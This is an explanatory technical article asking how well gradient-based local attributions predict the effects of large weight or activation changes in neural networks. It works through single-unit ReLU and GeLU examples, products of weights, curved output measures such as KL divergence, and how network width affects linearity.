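# Do local attributions in a neural network predict the effect of large changes? Tests near activation boundaries

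## Local attributions and the effects of large changes

A local attribution is an estimate of how much one part of a neural network matters for one of the network's outputs. It comes from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes in response to a very small change in each part. Researchers in interpretability, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, rely heavily on these estimates. But they usually want to know the effect of a larger change, such as doubling a part's strength or removing it. The gradient describes the network at only one point, so it isn't guaranteed to predict that effect accurately, though it often comes close. Researchers find out how close it comes, in which networks and for how large a change, by making the large change and measuring the output.

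### The gradient's prediction and the finite effect

A network is a function f(x; W). The input x is an image or text turned into numbers. W is the full list of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One complete setting of the weights is a parameter point, and W usually means the point where training stopped. The value of f is whatever number the researcher chooses to measure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives as examples the probability of a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) and its logit, the raw score from which a language model computes that probability.

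A neural network has hidden units between its input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, written z. The unit's activation is the output of a fixed nonlinear function applied to z.

A parameter direction v has one entry for each weight, and moving along it by an amount δ gives the weights W + δv. If v has a single nonzero entry, one weight moves. If it has many, many weights move together in fixed proportions, and v can then stand for a whole working part of the network. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, learn such directions from gradients and call them subnetworks. The slope of f along v at W is the gradient multiplied entry by entry with v and summed. That leaves two quantities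 to compare:

gradient's prediction = δ × (slope of f along v at W)

finite effect = f(x; W + δv) − f(x; W)

The prediction can be computed from the trained network alone, but measuring the finite effect means changing the weights and running the network again.

Suppose the output increases linearly with δ, rising by 2 for each unit. At δ = 3, the prediction and the finite effect are both 6. Now suppose the output starts with the same slope but curves downward, changing by 2δ − δ². At δ = 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 and the effect is 0.19, which is close enough for most purposes. At δ = 1, the prediction is twice the effect. At δ = 2, the output is back at its starting value, and at δ = 3 it has fallen by 3, although the prediction was a rise of 6.

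The linear regime is the range of δ over which prediction and effect stay close. Its width depends on the error tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% of the prediction, the bent curve leaves the regime at δ = 0.1, while the straight line never leaves it. The two curves differ in curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the direction. On a smooth curve, the error of a small move is roughly proportional to curvature times δ², so halving the move cuts the error to about a quarter.

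The finite effect exactly equals δ times the average slope along the path from W to W + δv. The gradient's prediction uses the starting slope instead of the average. On the bent curve, the slope falls from 2 to −4 by δ = 3 and averages −1, so the effect is 3 × −1 = −3, which matches the measured drop. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same identity for inputs, where setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's value times the average slope along the way.

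The literature uses "local" in several ways. Ancona and colleagues use it only for the slope. In their example, a saver's capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. By slope, the second investment matters more. But if the saver put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the capital comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. Ancona and colleagues call slope times amount a global attribution, because it concerns removing a feature entirely. In a linear model, it equals the effect of removal exactly. In a network, slope times amount is still local in a broader sense, which covers any importance estimate computed from the gradient at a single point. "Local explanation" often means an explanation of one particular input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats that sense as separate from the size of the change.

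### ReLU, GeLU and the corner

Much of a network's nonlinearity comes from the activation function in each hidden unit. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(z, 0), where z is the unit's pre-activation. The output is zero when z is negative and equals z when z is positive, so the graph is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. A unit's activation boundary is the set of weights or inputs for which z = 0.

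Chrisman and colleagues write that in networks which are otherwise linear, local attributions should represent global ones perfectly "up until the ReLU discontinuities". The phrase can mislead, because ReLU's output is continuous and only its slope jumps. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with one ReLU whose bias is −10. As its input rises past 10, the output increases continuously from zero, while the slope switches from 0 to 1. Just below 10 the gradient is zero, as it would be at an input of −1,000, so it doesn't indicate how close the input is to the point where the slope changes.

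The Gaussian error linear unit, or GeLU, is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Its output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Its slope at z = 0 is one half, and on the negative side the graph dips a little below zero before it flattens out. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, describe the function as a way to smooth a ReLU and say that it has curvature at all points. Strictly, the second derivative passes through zero at z = ±√2, but no stretch of the graph is straight. So if a change moves only one unit's pre-activation, in proportion to δ, the gradient's prediction for a ReLU is exact up to the boundary and can be wrong beyond it. For a GeLU, the prediction is slightly off almost from the start, and the error changes smoothly.

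### Changing weights and changing activations

An intervention is a deliberate change to a weight, a component or an activation, followed by a measurement of the outputs. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component, wholly or in part. The researcher must choose a value to replace what was removed. Zhang and colleagues list zero and an average value as the usual choices, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts the difficulty of picking a reference value among the drawbacks of large perturbations. The replacement value also fixes the size of the change. Replacing an activation of value a with zero means δ = −a, even if that change extends beyond the linear regime.

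Gradients can be computed for both weights and activations, but interventions on the two behave differently. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) intervene on activations. They add δ to an activation after the network computes it, then let the network compute the rest, so nothing upstream changes. They estimate the effect as δ times the slope of the output with respect to that activation.

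A weight change applies to every input, but its effect depends on the input. If a unit's incoming weights change by δu, its pre-activation on input x changes by δ(u·x). When u·x is zero, the pre-activation does not change, however large δ is, but on another input the same δ may move the unit across its activation boundary.

Weights also multiply one another. If an input x passes through a weight a and then a weight b, with no nonlinear functions, the output is abx. Adding δ to both weights gives (a + δ)(b + δ)x, which contains a δ² term, so the output is not linear in δ. Adding δ to the activation between the two weights instead changes the output linearly. So if local attributions predict the effects of changing activations, that is only weak evidence that they predict the effects of changing weights.

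### Size and selectivity

The claim that local attributions "work" for large changes may refer to magnitude or to selectivity. Attributions predict magnitude if the slope multiplied by a large δ is close to the finite effect. They are selective if outputs that depend on the component change and outputs with near-zero attribution do not. Chrisman and colleagues refer to selectivity when they write of "inactive subnetworks remaining inactive as we move through parameter space".

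A direction can still be selective, changing one output but not another, when extrapolation from local attributions fails. Suppose output A follows the bent curve described earlier and output B doesn't use the weights being changed. B has zero attribution and stays the same whether δ is 3 or 300, while the prediction for A at δ = 3 has the wrong sign. Someone who wanted to change A without affecting B could still use this direction and find a suitable strength by trial.

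If the gradient predicted every output exactly at every δ, an output with zero attribution would never move. In practice, researchers check predictions on only some outputs, often those with large attributions, and a good fit there doesn't show that the gradient predicts the others well. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points to the function log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that is almost flat for very negative z. At z = −6 its slope is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts that raising z by 10 will raise the output by 0.025, but the output rises by about 4. If the same intervention moves a second output along a straight line, extrapolation is exact for that output, but selectivity still fails because the first output moved despite its near-zero attribution. Whether an attribution counts as near zero also depends on δ. An output that is linear with a slope of 0.01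 changes by 5 when δ is 500, as the gradient predicts.

Testing components one at a time also does not establish selectivity. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs whose output stays at 1 as long as the inputs add up to at least 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is zero, and setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The gradient and the single ablations agree, but neither shows that the output depends entirely on the two inputs together.

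### Why researchers start from gradients and then intervene

The main argument for gradients is that they take less compute than direct tests. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the slope for every component in one backward pass from the output, while a direct test needs a separate forward run for each component. Qwen 3 8B, one of the language models that Ernst and colleagues study, has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each (the parts that carry information between words). Each head outputs 128 numbers, so there are 147,456 activations to test at a single position in a single prompt. Components can also interact, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for twenty components.

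This problem arises with weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Its method splits a network's weights into components. On any given input, most of these components should be removable, partly or fully and in any combination. Checking this directly was intractable, so the method used gradient attributions, which the paper describes as "somewhat accurate in many circumstances, but not always".

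*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined ablations of single features in language models. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a long, mostly zero list. Gradients correctly predicted the sign of the measured effect far more often than probes, classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. This is an advantage over the simpler method, though predicting only the sign is a weak test.

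Ernst and colleagues found cases where the prediction got even the sign of the effect wrong. On a task of translating English words into French, they ranked activations in Llama 3.2 3B by predicted effect, using a gradient modified to be more reliable than the raw one. They then sampled from the 16 activations with the largest predicted increase in the correct answer's logit and changed them, singly and in pairs. Some of them lowered the logit instead. The logit responded nonlinearly to changes in a single activation, and the best strength for one activation depended on the other in the pair. One task and a handful of activations are too few to give an error rate, but the failures were among the activations ranked highest. A plausible reason is that the predicted effect is the slope times the size of the change, so ranking by it favours large changes, which are the most likely to leave the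 linear regime.

The usual routine, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, is therefore to rank components by gradient and then intervene on the top-ranked ones. This catches components whose gradient scores overstate their effects, but it misses components with near-zero scores and large finite effects, because nobody tests them. Screening by gradient thus assumes selectivity at the one step where no measurement checks it.

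Chrisman and colleagues, whose own method depends on local gradients, call it "somewhat surprising" that these gradients work as well as they do. They suspect that large networks have more weights than they need, which would leave wide regions around the trained point where the gradient is still a reasonable approximation. They also acknowledge that some parameter directions may curve too strongly for any local attribution to be useful.

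## One hidden unit: where ReLU and GeLU depart from the gradient's prediction

A local attribution can fail even in a network with one hidden unit and one adjustable weight, which is small enough to check by hand. Let the output be act(z), where act is the activation function, z = wx − 0.5 is the pre-activation, and x is the input. The bias stays at −0.5. The only parameter direction is w, which starts at 1, so moving by δ gives the weight 1 + δ. The slope of the output with respect to w is x times the slope of the activation function at z.

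### One ReLU

For a ReLU with input x = 1, the pre-activation z is 0.5, so the unit is on, its output is 0.5, and the slope is 1. If w falls by 1, the gradient predicts a change of −1, which would bring the output to −0.5, but a ReLU's output can't be negative. The output actually falls until w = 0.5, where z reaches zero, and then stays at zero. The finite effect is therefore −0.5, half the prediction.

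When x = 0.4, the pre-activation is −0.1, so the unit is off and its attribution is exactly 0. The gradient therefore predicts that no change in w, however large, will affect the output. But the pre-activation reaches zero at w = 1.25, and the unit switches on. Beyond that point the output rises 0.4 times as fast as w, reaching 0.3 at w = 2.

At x = 1 the weight's attribution was correctly nonzero but did not match the size of the effect. At x = 0.4 selectivity failed, because the output changed even though the attribution was zero.

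A ReLU reaches its activation boundary when δ equals −z divided by the rate at which z changes with δ. In this example that rate is x, so the crossing point is −0.5/1 = −0.5 for the first input and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for the second. If several incoming weights move together in proportions u, the rate is u·x. One forward pass gives both z and the rate, so if only a unit's incoming weights move, a researcher can find the edge of its linear regime without changing any weights. This calculation requires the value of z as well as the gradient.

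Each input x has its own crossing point, at w = 0.5/x. Raising w from 1 to 2 switches the unit on for inputs between 0.25 and 0.5, and leaves its state unchanged for all other inputs between 0 and 1. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this for whole networks. For a given set of inputs, the space of weights divides into regions, and changing the weights within a region doesn't change which inputs turn each unit on.

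When researchers average attributions over a dataset, a prediction can look decent on average and still fail completely on particular inputs. Suppose the inputs range evenly from 0 to 1. For w of at least 0.5, the average output is (w − 0.5)²/(2w), which is a smooth curve. Its slope at w = 1 is 0.375, so the gradient predicts that the average output will rise by 0.375 by w = 2. The actual rise is 0.4375, so the prediction is only a seventh too low. The whole shortfall comes from the quarter of the inputs for which the unit switched on. The gradient predicted no change for those inputs and was exactly right for the other three quarters.

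### The same changes with a GeLU

The GeLU function z·Φ(z) has slope Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal bell curve at z. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, explains the two terms using a gate that passes z when z exceeds a random threshold from the standard normal distribution, and otherwise passes zero. GeLU is the gate's average output, and Φ(z) is the probability that the gate is open. Raising z slightly raises the value that passes through the open gate, which contributes Φ(z) to the slope. It also opens the gate slightly more often, which contributes zφ(z). When z is negative, this second effect lowers the output, because the gate passes a negative number more often.

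At x = 0.4 the pre-activation is again −0.1. The two terms of the slope are 0.460 and −0.040, which sum to 0.420. Multiplying by x gives a predicted change of 0.168 when w rises by 1. The output actually rises by 0.231, from −0.046 to 0.185. The prediction is about a quarter too low, whereas with the ReLU it missed the entire effect.

The prediction can be much worse for a larger change. Suppose the pre-activation goes from −2 to 1. At −2, Φ(z) is 0.023 and zφ(z) is −0.108, so the slope is −0.085 and the predicted change is 3 × −0.085, or about −0.26. The actual change is +0.89. The prediction has the wrong sign because GeLU is not monotone. As z increases, its output falls to a minimum of about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75, then rises. Rossi points out that GeLU is therefore not a monotone smoothing of ReLU.

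A single ReLU cannot produce this error. Its slope is never negative, so if z rises, the gradient predicts either a rise or no change. But GeLU has a negative slope everywhere to the left of its minimum. At the minimum, the slope is zero, so a unit there has zero attribution even though raising z by 1 raises the output by about 0.32.

The following table gives the predicted and actual changes in output for five moves of z.

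| z moves from … to … | ReLU, predicted | ReLU, actual | GeLU, predicted | GeLU, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 to −0.5 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.50 |
| −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| −2 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.26 | 0.89 |
| −4 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.003 | 0.84 |
| 3 to −1 | −4.00 | −3.00 | −4.05 | −3.15 |

The gradient's prediction is more accurate for GeLU than for ReLU on the two short moves near zero. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary, so the slope on one side is entirely wrong for the other. GeLU's slope climbs gradually, from −0.129 at z = −√2 to 1.129 at z = √2. A unit near zero therefore starts with a slope between those of the two sides, which is a reasonable estimate for a move in either direction. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the symmetry behind this, showing that the slope at −z is one minus the slope at z.

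ReLU and GeLU are nearly equal far from zero. The gap between them is |z|Φ(−|z|), a special case of a formula in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026). It peaks at about 0.17 when |z| ≈ 0.75, then shrinks to 0.05 at |z| = 2 and 0.004 at |z| = 3. When a GeLU unit starts far from zero, its slope is close to 0 or 1, as for a ReLU, and a move that carries it across zero produces much the same error in the gradient's prediction.

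The standard normal curve sets the width of the region where GeLU differs noticeably from ReLU, so the effect of the smoothing depends on the size of the pre-activations. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) uses a family of functions, z·Φ(βz), that runs from GeLU at β = 1 towards ReLU as β grows. Setting β = 10 has the same effect as making a GeLU's incoming weights and bias ten times larger and dividing its output by ten. With β = 10 and x = 0.4, the gradient predicts that raising w from 1 to 2 will change the output by −0.03, but the actual change is +0.32. The gradient predicted the effect of the same change fairly well for an ordinary GeLU, but here it gets the sign wrong. A GeLU network with large pre-activations therefore gets little benefit from its smoothness.

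Rossi trained small image classifiers with a close relative of GeLU that is curved between about −1.25 and 1.25 and straight outside that range. In one architecture, 88.6% of the pre-activations lay in the curved part, 9.4% below it and 2% above it. If GeLU networks are similar, the gradient's prediction for most of their units is slightly off for almost any change in pre-activation, but seldom badly off for a small one. These figures come from one small architecture, though, and the proportions could be quite different in a large language model.

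*Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports some experimental support for GeLU's advantage. Its method works in the opposite direction, estimating gradients from finite changes. The estimates consistently had higher cosine similarity (how closely two vectors align) when the network used GeLU units rather than ReLU units, which the paper attributes to GeLU's bounded curvature. Such methods normally use small steps, so the result is only weak evidence about a move from −4 to 1.

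### How large the error can get

The curvature of a GeLU is φ(z)(2 − z²). *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) shows that it has a maximum of about 0.80 at z = 0 and a minimum of about −0.11 at z = ±2. Beyond ±2, it quickly approaches zero.

Taylor's theorem turns curvature into an exact error. Write f(t) for the output after a move of t, and f″(t) for the curvature there. Then for a smooth function

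error = finite effect − prediction = ∫₀^δ (δ − t) f″(t) dt

The factor δ − t has a simple meaning. Curvature at t changes the slope from that point onwards, and the changed slope acts over the remaining distance, δ − t. Curvature met early in the move therefore counts for more than curvature met late. Replacing f″ by its largest absolute value along the path gives a bound:

|error| ≤ (δ²/2) × (largest curvature along the path)

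In the single-unit example, changing w by δ moves z by xδ, so the error is at most 0.80 × (xδ)²/2. For x = 0.4 and δ = 1 the bound is 0.064, and the actual error is 0.063. The two values are close because z stays between −0.1 and 0.3, where the curvature is near its peak.

For the move from −2 to 1, the bound is 3.6 and the actual error is 1.14. The curvature varies a lot along this path, and at −2 it has the opposite sign from its value near zero. So adding a second-order term based on the curvature at −2 would change the prediction from −0.26 to −0.74, further from the true change of +0.89. Second-order corrections can still help with short moves.

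The bound also grows too fast for long moves. A GeLU's slope always lies between −0.129 and 1.129, so the average slope along any path differs from the starting slope by at most 1.26. The error therefore can't exceed 1.26 times the distance z moves, and this limit is tighter than the bound once z moves more than about 3.2. Omae and colleagues warn that higher-order terms dominate a second-order approximation once the weights have moved more than 1. That is too simple as a general rule, because for a single unit the relevant distance is how far the pre-activation z moves. With x = 0.4, a weight change of 1 moves z by only 0.4.

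The curvature bound doesn't work for ReLU, which has no curvature on either side of the corner and no finite curvature at it. Dauphin and colleagues show what happens in between. As β grows in their family of functions, the curvature squeezes into a band of width roughly 1/β around zero and its height grows in proportion to β, while the total area under it stays at 1. They conclude that a spike of area 1 at zero describes ReLU's second derivative better than a value of 0 everywhere. Putting such spikes into the integral gives the error for any output made of straight pieces:

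error = sum, over the boundaries crossed, of (jump in slope) × (distance travelled beyond the boundary)

This reproduces both ReLU examples. At x = 0.4, the slope jumps from 0 to 0.4 at δ = 0.25, with 0.75 of the change remaining, so the error is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. At x = 1, the weight is falling, so the slope in the direction of the change starts at −1 and jumps by 1 to 0. Half a unit of the change remains, so the error is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the actual effect is −0.5 rather than the predicted −1.

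Both errors are positive because ReLU is convex, so the actual change in its output is never below the gradient's prediction. A negative outgoing weight reverses the sign of the error. In a wide layer with outgoing weights of both signs, some of the errors can cancel.

ReLU errors also shrink less reliably as the move gets smaller. If the move ends before the boundary, the error is exactly zero. But if the unit starts just short of the boundary, nearly the whole move lies beyond it, and halving the move only about halves the error. On a smooth curve, halving the move would cut the error to about a quarter.

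The second derivative computed by software can't reveal a nearby ReLU boundary because, as Dauphin and colleagues note, practical implementations return 0 for it everywhere, including at the corner. They found that this affected training when they penalized the size of the gradient in image classifiers, because the weight updates then depend on the second derivative. Without the penalty, ReLU and GeLU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection. As the penalty grew, the GeLU networks improved up to a point and the ReLU networks got worse.

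Dauphin and colleagues then changed only the second derivatives that the software used for each function, leaving the outputs the same. They gave ReLU's second derivative a smooth bump near zero and removed GeLU's curvature. How useful the penalty was depended on whether this second-order information was present. The experiment was about training rather than attribution, but it shows that two networks with nearly the same outputs can provide very different second-order information about how they behave at nearby inputs.

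### Products of weights

The gradient's prediction can also be wrong when no unit comes near a boundary. One example is u·ReLU(wx) with u = w = x = 1 and no bias. The output is 1, and its derivative with respect to each weight is 1. If both weights rise by 1, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 2, but it rises by 3, from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. The ReLU stays on throughout. If both weights change by any δ above −1, the output is (1 + δ)² = 1 + 2δ + δ². The gradient's prediction omits the δ² term, which is 1 in this example.

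*Rethinking Activation Functions* (Peng, Zheng and Liu, 2026) gives the general form for a network with one hidden layer. While every ReLU keeps its state, the second derivative of the output along a direction in weight space is twice the product of the change in the outgoing weights, the units' on-or-off states, and the change in the incoming weights applied to the input. If only one layer's weights change, one of these factors is zero, so the second derivative is zero and the gradient's prediction is exact up to the first boundary. In the example, raising w alone by 1 adds exactly 1 to the output, as predicted.

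More layers make the error larger. Suppose a signal of size 1 passes through L layers, each with a weight of 1 and an active ReLU, and every weight changes by δ. The output changes from 1 to (1 + δ)^L, while the gradient predicts a change of L × δ. With four layers, doubling every weight increases the output by 15, but the gradient predicts an increase of 4. With δ = 0.1, the predicted change of 0.40 is still fairly close to the actual change of 0.46.

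Removing the weights produces the opposite error. Setting δ = −1 removes them all, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The gradient predicts a fall of L, so it overstates the effect fourfold for a chain of four layers. This happens because deleting any one of the four weights would remove the whole signal, and the gradient adds up the four effects as if each could happen in full. An attribution for a component that spans several layers can therefore be much too large even when every unit stays on until the component is removed.

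Multiplying weights can also make an attribution zero, even without an activation boundary. If two consecutive weights start at zero with no activation function between them, raising both by δ changes the output from zero to δ²x. The attribution is still zero, because the slope at the start is zero for every input.

For an ordinary ReLU network of any depth, the output between boundaries is a polynomial in δ, because each layer multiplies its input by weights of the form W + δv and each ReLU multiplies the result by 1 or 0. The polynomial's degree is at most the number of layers whose weights change. At a boundary, the output changes from one polynomial to another without a jump, but its slope usually jumps. If only the weights feeding a unit change, its pre-activation is a straight line in δ, so the unit switches at most once. If weights in earlier layers change too, the pre-activation can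 curve and cross zero more than once.

The error from crossing an activation boundary adds to the error from multiplying two changing weights. If the unit from the start of the section has an outgoing weight u = 1, the output is u·ReLU(wx − 0.5). With x still at 0.4, raising both weights from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, but the attribution is 0. The unit switches on at δ = 0.25, where the slope jumps from 0 to 0.5. This jump contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 over the remaining distance of 0.75. The output also curves upwards after the boundary, with a second derivative of 0.8, which contributes the remaining 0.8 × 0.75²/2 = 0.225 of the effect.

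In a GeLU network, the curvature of the units and the products of weights both act along the whole path, so one unit's curvature is a poor predictor of the error in the output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between a unit's own curvature and the whole network's in the language models they tested.

### Curved output measures

So far we have measured the network's output. Researchers often measure a function of the output instead, and that function may be curved. Chrisman and colleagues, for instance, compute their gradients from the difference between the output and a reference output, the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. They measure this difference with a normalised squared error for their toy networks and with KL divergence for trained networks that output probabilities. KL divergence measures how far one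 probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and never negative.

The gradient can mispredict the effect of a large change even in a perfectly linear network. Suppose the output is 1, the reference is 3, and the measure is their squared difference, which is 4. The measure's slope with respect to the output is −4, so if the output rises by 2, the gradient predicts a drop of 8, to −4. But a squared difference cannot be negative. The actual drop is 4, because the output has reached the reference. If the output rises by 4, it overshoots the reference by 2, and the squared difference is 4 again.

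KL divergence behaves similarly. Take an output with two options and equal logits, each with probability 0.5, and a reference that gives the first option 0.9. The divergence of the output from the reference is 0.37, and its slope with respect to the first logit is −0.4. By linear extrapolation, raising that logit by 2 should lower the divergence by 0.8. But the divergence can't fall below zero, and the actual drop is just under 0.37. Probabilities have the same problem, since a straight line through a probability of 0.5 soon passes 1.

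With a curved measure, every attribution can also be zero even when changes to the network have an effect. This happens if the reference is the network's own original output. The squared error or divergence is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero for every weight, but any change that moves the output still raises the measure. Chrisman and colleagues use another input's output as the reference, which avoids this unless the two outputs are the same.

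Dauphin and colleagues split the curvature of a loss into two parts, and the same split works for any smooth measure of the output. Along a parameter direction, for a single output y and a measure D,

curvature of D = (curvature of D in y) × (slope of y)² + (slope of D in y) × (curvature of y)

The first term comes from the output measure and would remain if the network were linear, while the second comes from the network itself. Both appear in the earlier example u·ReLU(wx) when the measure is the squared distance from a reference of 4. The output starts at 1, so the measure is 9, and the gradient predicts that raising both weights by 1 will lower it by 12. If the network were linear, the output would rise to 3 and the measure would drop by only 8. The output actually rises to 4, and the measure drops by 9. The curvature of the measure alone would make the predicted drop too large by 4,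 and the product of the weights reduces that error to 3.

Which part is larger depends on how far the output is from the reference. In a small network trained to imitate another one, Peng and colleagues compared the largest curvature of the squared loss with the largest curvature from the output measure alone. The two stayed close after the first 100 training updates. This is expected when a network fits its targets, because the slope of the loss in y approaches zero, and so does the network's own term. A reference output from an unrelated input is usually far from the network's output, so the slope of D stays large and the network's curvature still matters.

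Of the three sources of error, the output measure is the easiest to remove. A researcher can record the raw output or the logit, for which the first term is zero, and then compute the squared error or the divergence from those values. The other two sources, boundaries and products of weights, are part of the network, so changing what is recorded does not remove them.

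## Many hidden units: when a wide network stays close to linear

Gradients can still be useful for predicting the effect of a sizeable weight change in a large network, even though any such change will push some of its thousands of hidden units across their activation boundaries. With a single unit, one crossing can make the gradient's prediction miss the whole effect. One reason wide networks can be different is that each unit contributes little to the output, and a change spread over all the units shifts each one only slightly.

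### Spreading a change over many units

The estimate below is a rough calculation for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, whose output is the sum of the activations divided by √m. It assumes that the input has length 1 and that the incoming weights are random, so the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution across units. It also assumes that only the incoming weights change, and that this change raises every pre-activation by the same amount.

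Let R be the total distance the weights move, which is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. If all m units share the movement evenly, each unit's weights move by R/√m, and its pre-activation rises by R/√m too. About half the units are on, and each of these adds its rise, divided by √m, to the output:

predicted effect = (m/2) × (R/√m) × (1/√m) = R/2

The error comes from the units that switch on along the way, which started less than R/√m below zero. The standard normal curve has a height of about 0.4 at zero, so there are about m × 0.4R/√m = 0.4R√m of them. On average they cross halfway through the move, so they end up at R/(2√m):

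error = 0.4R√m × R/(2√m) × (1/√m) = 0.2R²/√m

The effect is of order R and the error is of order R²/√m, so the relative error, 0.4R/√m, shrinks as the network gets wider.

If the same total movement goes into only k of the m units, each of their pre-activations rises by R/√k, and the predicted effect falls to (R/2)√(k/m). The error is still 0.2R²/√m, because fewer units cross their activation boundaries but each one moves further. The relative error is therefore 0.4R/√k, which doesn't depend on the width m.

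| Units moved | Width m | R | Shift per unit | Units crossing | Predicted effect | Error | Relative error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 34 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 37% |

In every row the relative error is roughly 0.4 times the shift in each pre-activation, so width reduces the error only if it makes that shift smaller. For a component of 100 units, the other 9,900 don't reduce the error. If a researcher wants the component to change the output by 0.5, as in the last row, the extra width increases the error, because each unit now has a tenth of the influence on the output and has to be pushed ten times as far.

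This matters for interpretability because many of its methods are designed to find components that involve only a few units. But a small component can also involve many units. The directions that Chrisman and colleagues learn are low-rank, meaning that a few patterns of weights are enough to describe them, but a low-rank change can still affect every unit in a layer.

The assumptions affect the numbers more than the overall pattern. If the outgoing weights have mixed signs and every shift still pushes the output upwards, the errors partly cancel. The typical error at R = 1 is then about 0.01 for 100 units and 0.0004 for 10,000. If the outgoing weights also change, the product of the outgoing and incoming changes adds another error of order R²/√m. Replacing ReLU with GeLU barely changes the error. A GeLU's curvature, averaged over standard normal pre-activations, is about 0.42, which gives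 an error of 0.21R²/√m. The two functions can differ greatly for one unit, but these differences mostly average out over many units. The assumption that the weights are random is the most likely to fail in practice, because training can leave a network with a few units that matter far more than the rest.

### Curvature and the tangent kernel

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, derive the same factor of 1/√m for smooth activation functions. They use the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of weights. In their simplest network, which has one hidden layer and fixed outgoing weights, the Hessian is zero except on the diagonal, because changing one unit's weight doesn't affect another unit's slope. Each diagonal entry is at most of order 1/√m, so the curvature along any direction of length 1 is too. The gradient's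 m entries are also of order 1/√m, which gives it a length of order 1. As the network widens, the slope in the steepest direction therefore stays about the same size, while the curvature in that direction shrinks toward zero.

The same formulas show that widening the network doesn't make it closer to linear along a single unit's weight. The slope and the curvature along that weight are both of order 1/√m, so their ratio doesn't improve with width.

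Researchers often study linearity through the tangent kernel. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those inputs, and it measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output on the other. If the output is linear in the weights, these gradients and the kernel stay constant as the weights change. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a constant kernel implies the model is linear in its weights.

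Their result extends to deeper networks, including convolutional and residual ones, where the bound on curvature depends on the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result holds with high probability within any fixed distance of the random starting weights, but it requires a linear output layer and no narrow layer in the middle. They tested both conditions by training ReLU networks on 60 synthetic data points.

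In the first test, two networks shared the same weights throughout training. One had a linear output and the other added a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. As the width rose from 30 to a million, the linear network's kernel changed less and less during training, while the softmax network's kernel changed substantially at every width. A researcher who extrapolates probabilities instead of logits can therefore lose the benefit of width entirely. In the second test, the network had two hidden layers of 10,000 units with a narrower one between them. The kernel's change fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width, which ranged from 3 to 1,000. A network with many weights can therefore still be far from linear if one of its hidden layers has only a few units.

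### Closer boundaries, smaller jumps

As a network grows, its nearest activation boundary gets closer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, study this for changes to the input with fixed weights. For each unit, they divide the size of the pre-activation by the length of its gradient with respect to the input. The smallest result over all units is the distance to the nearest boundary. They prove that, at random starting weights, the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of units.

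They then trained fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured the distance at 10,000 random input points. Throughout training, it stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, or about 0.002 to 0.0075 for a network with 200 units. The number of boundaries along a line through the inputs started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, and then recovered. At least by these measures, trained networks looked much like random ones.

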